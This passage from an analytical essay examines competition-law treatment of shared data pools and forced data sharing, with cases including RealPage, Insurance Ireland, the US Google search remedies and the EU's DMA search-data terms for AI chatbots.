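The first problem can arise even if nobody sees a rival's records. If two insurers with equal numbers of claims learn that their combined average cost per claim is $5,000, the one whose own average is $4,800 can work out that the other's is $5,200. In a pool of twenty similar insurers, the same average would reveal little about any one of them.

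A shared model can also help competitors coordinate prices. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords using their private data. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when its software recommends rents. The settlement would still let it train its models on private data that is at least a year old. The delay makes it harder for landlords to follow one another's current prices. A data pool used to train a pricing model might need a similar delay.

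Both the United States and Europe have long treated exclusion from a pool as a possible violation of competition law. The Associated Press, a cooperative through which newspapers shared news, had rules that let members block their local competitors from joining. The US Supreme Court held in 1945 that these rules were illegal. In Asnef-Equifax (2006), the EU's highest court said that a shared register of borrowers' credit records was generally acceptable if the market was not highly concentrated, lenders could not identify one another, and all lenders could join on non-discriminatory terms.

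### Insurance Ireland

Insurance Ireland, the trade association of Irish insurers, ran a shared database of past claims called Insurance Link. Insurers could use it to detect fraud and to check whether a new customer had undisclosed past claims. An insurer without access risked attracting customers whom its competitors would charge more because they could see those customers' records.

The European Commission raided companies in the Irish motor insurance market in 2017 and opened a formal case against the association Insurance Ireland in 2019. In June 2021 it set out its preliminary view that, since at least 2009, Insurance Ireland had arbitrarily delayed or in practice denied access to its shared database to companies with a legitimate interest in joining. The Commission feared that this raised those companies' costs, worsened their service and discouraged them from entering the Irish market.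 The case was therefore about excluding companies, whereas authorities more often worry about what members of a shared database might learn from it.

Insurance Ireland offered commitments, and the Commission made them binding for ten years in June 2022. Insurers no longer need to belong to the association to use the database. An independent officer decides on applications using fair and objective criteria, and applicants can appeal. Fees must reflect costs. The decision does not establish that the association broke the law, but if the association breaks the commitments, the Commission can fine it without proving the original case.

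The remedy left the database intact and opened it to outsiders. This approach suits records that every insurer needs and that members already hold. But the remedy came thirteen years after the alleged exclusion began, and an AI start-up that had to wait that long for access to a pool would probably have closed.

### Guidance on pools and what federated learning changes

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors suggest that members of a data pool should in principle see only their own information and aggregated information from the other members, and that an independent party could manage the data. They also warn that an exclusive exchange of information can put outsiders at a serious disadvantage.

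The EU's rules on technology licences expired in April 2026. In its September 2025 draft of their replacement, the Commission proposed assessing some data licences similarly to patent and software licences. The proposal covers databases protected by copyright or the EU's special database right, when the licensee uses them to produce goods or services. Under the draft, the 2023 guidelines would still cover data exchange between competitors.

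American companies have less guidance. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, partly because these did not address technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing. The agencies offered no replacement at the time, so companies have had to rely mainly on court decisions. A law on joint research gives some protection. Courts must weigh a joint research project's benefits against its harms, and firms that notify the authorities of the project generally face only actual damages, instead of triple damages, if they lose a private lawsuit.

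Federated learning reduces the risk that members see one another's records. In MELLODDY, each drug company also kept private the part of the model that would have revealed its tests. But federated learning doesn't stop the shared model from helping members set similar prices. Five insurers could keep all their records private and still train a model that recommends the same premium to each of them. A model that flags fraudulent claims carries much less of this risk.

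Building a good model does not oblige the companies that improved OpenFold3 through Apheris to admit every biotech. Their position would be closer to Insurance Ireland's if they held most of the useful data in a market, nobody could compete without it, and they turned away qualified applicants. Public protein structures and projects such as OpenBind make it harder to show that nobody could compete without the companies' data.

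### Google's search data in the United States

The most important US test of forced data sharing is the Google search case. In August 2024 a federal court held that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, partly through its default-placement contracts. Judge Amit Mehta ordered remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment that December.

According to the government's brief, the court found that the contracts gave Google more searches, that Google used the resulting data to improve its results, and that rivals lacked the volume to do the same. The contracts also brought in money for the next round of payments. This is a judicial finding that a data flywheel helped to entrench a company, but the judge declined to estimate how much of Google's scale came from the contracts.

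The judgment gives "Qualified Competitors" several things:

- a one-time snapshot of certain data from Google's index of web pages
- certain data about users' searches and how they respond to the results
- Google's search results and text ads for up to five years, while they build their own services

In the first year, a competitor can use Google's search results for at most 40% of its queries, and the limit then falls. The falling limit gives the competitor a reason to build its own search engine. According to the court's opinion, Google does not have to share data about ads. The law firm Winston & Strawn says Google also does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or trained models. Competitors pay for the data, and the index snapshot is priced at marginal cost, according to coverage quoted in Tsai's *Google Search Remedies*.

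To qualify, a company must meet security and privacy standards and have a plan to invest and compete with Google in one of the monopolised markets. AI companies can also qualify. The judge saw chatbots that draw on search as a potential threat to Google and did not want Google to repeat its conduct against them.

The order's remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google had not yet had to provide any data, because the licence terms, privacy safeguards and criteria for competitors were still missing. A five-member Technical Committee recommends these details. Also in May, the parties were arguing over whether Google's lawyers could see applicants' business plans, which might reveal how a start-up intended to compete with Google. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's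 *Order* (2026) let the lawyers request a plan only if they believed in good faith that they needed it to assess the application.

Google also asked the judge to suspend data sharing during its appeal. MLex (2026) reported that he refused in May because sharing was still months away. It added that Google will get 45 days' notice before any competitor gains access and can ask again. In October both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

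On appeal, Google argues that the judge should have worked out how much better its rivals would have done without the illegal contracts, and made up only that difference. The government replies that no court could work out how a changing industry would have developed over more than a decade, and that earlier decisions don't require courts to try. The government has also appealed against the judge's refusal to ban Google's payments for default placement. The judge accepted that distributors might stay with Google because it could pay them more. If they do, competitors could receive the data, improve their results and still have trouble reaching users.

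### Search data and AI chatbots in Europe

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires Google to share search data whether or not it has broken competition law. Google's first attempt to comply, in March 2024, attracted one licensee, which bought only a small sample. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission told Google in detail how it must comply. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out the new terms (Alphabet is Google's parent company), and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reviewed most of the Commission's reasoning.

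| | Google's 2024 programme | The Commission's 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Rare searches | Included only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed the same text in 13 months | Excluded if they contain rare terms or are unusually long |
| Delay | 4.5 months on average | At least a week, otherwise close to Google's own delay |
| AI chatbots with search | Not eligible | Eligible |
| Price | €1.6 million to €9.9 million for a quarter's full European data | Cost of sharing plus a limited return |
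| Longest access | Three years | Five years |

Google's old rule removed 90% to 100% of distinct searches from the data it shared, but only 30% to 40% of total search volume. A small search engine therefore received mostly popular searches. In the experiment by Klein and colleagues, Cliqz already had enough data on those. The new rule should preserve many more rare searches, though it still removes names, addresses and other unusual terms.

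Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines. The Commission replied that a chatbot's search component crawls, indexes and ranks pages like any other search engine. A company can qualify if it has offered search in the EU for two years. A company less than two years old can qualify if it has raised more than €50 million, a threshold that would exclude many start-ups. Both kinds of company also need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and must pass an independent audit.

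Chatbot companies may use the data to find and rank web pages but not to train general-purpose AI models. The Commission believes that Google's search data makes its chatbots better than ChatGPT and Claude at retrieving web content, and access to the data might narrow that gap. The data can't directly help a developer catch up in general reasoning or build a better model for tax law.

Google had to finish the anonymised dataset by November 2026 and has until January 2027 to settle the price, so it is too early to measure the effect. According to PPC Land, University of Antwerp researchers found that earlier DMA remedies had moved about six million EU users to the Firefox browser but still left Google with roughly 90% of search.

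### Privacy and the incentive to collect data

Removing names from search data does not always protect the people who made the searches. In 2006 the internet company AOL published three months of searches with a number in place of each user's name, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. The Commission's terms require each person's search history to be broken up and any combination of location, device and language to cover at least 1,000 users. Contracts forbid recipients from trying to identify anyone. These measures lower the risk, but breaking up the histories also removes the links between a person's searches that Schäfer and Sapi found useful.

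Google told reporters in April 2026 that its security team had linked searches in the Commission's proposed dataset to named people in less than two hours. The Commission revised the proposal before adopting it, so the result may not apply to the final version. The public consultation is a weak guide to the remaining risk because Google confirmed it had paid several respondents. An independent attempt to identify people in the finished dataset would be much better evidence.

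The benefits are also hard to predict. The government's brief says that Bing improved with the extra searches it got as the default in Microsoft's browser, until it was nearly as good as Google on Windows desktops. But estimates by Allcott and colleagues suggest that better results may win Bing few users.

Google argues in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that forced sharing discourages competitors from building their own products. This is a fair objection to supplying finished search results indefinitely, but the limit on their use falls over time, which answers much of it. A competitor that receives raw data must still do most of the work of building a product. Google would keep recording searches even if it had to share the data.

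The same terms would discourage a vendor from offering customers a discount in exchange for their logs. Suppose a vendor gave up $10 million in revenue to collect a year of coding logs, and sending a copy to a competitor cost $50,000. If the price were based on the cost of sharing, the competitor would pay slightly more than $50,000. The EU's terms allow Google an extra margin if its own use of the data does not cover the cost of collecting it, but they cap that margin at the profit margin of its search business. Even with a 40% margin, the competitor would pay under $100,000, less than 1% of what the vendor gave up.
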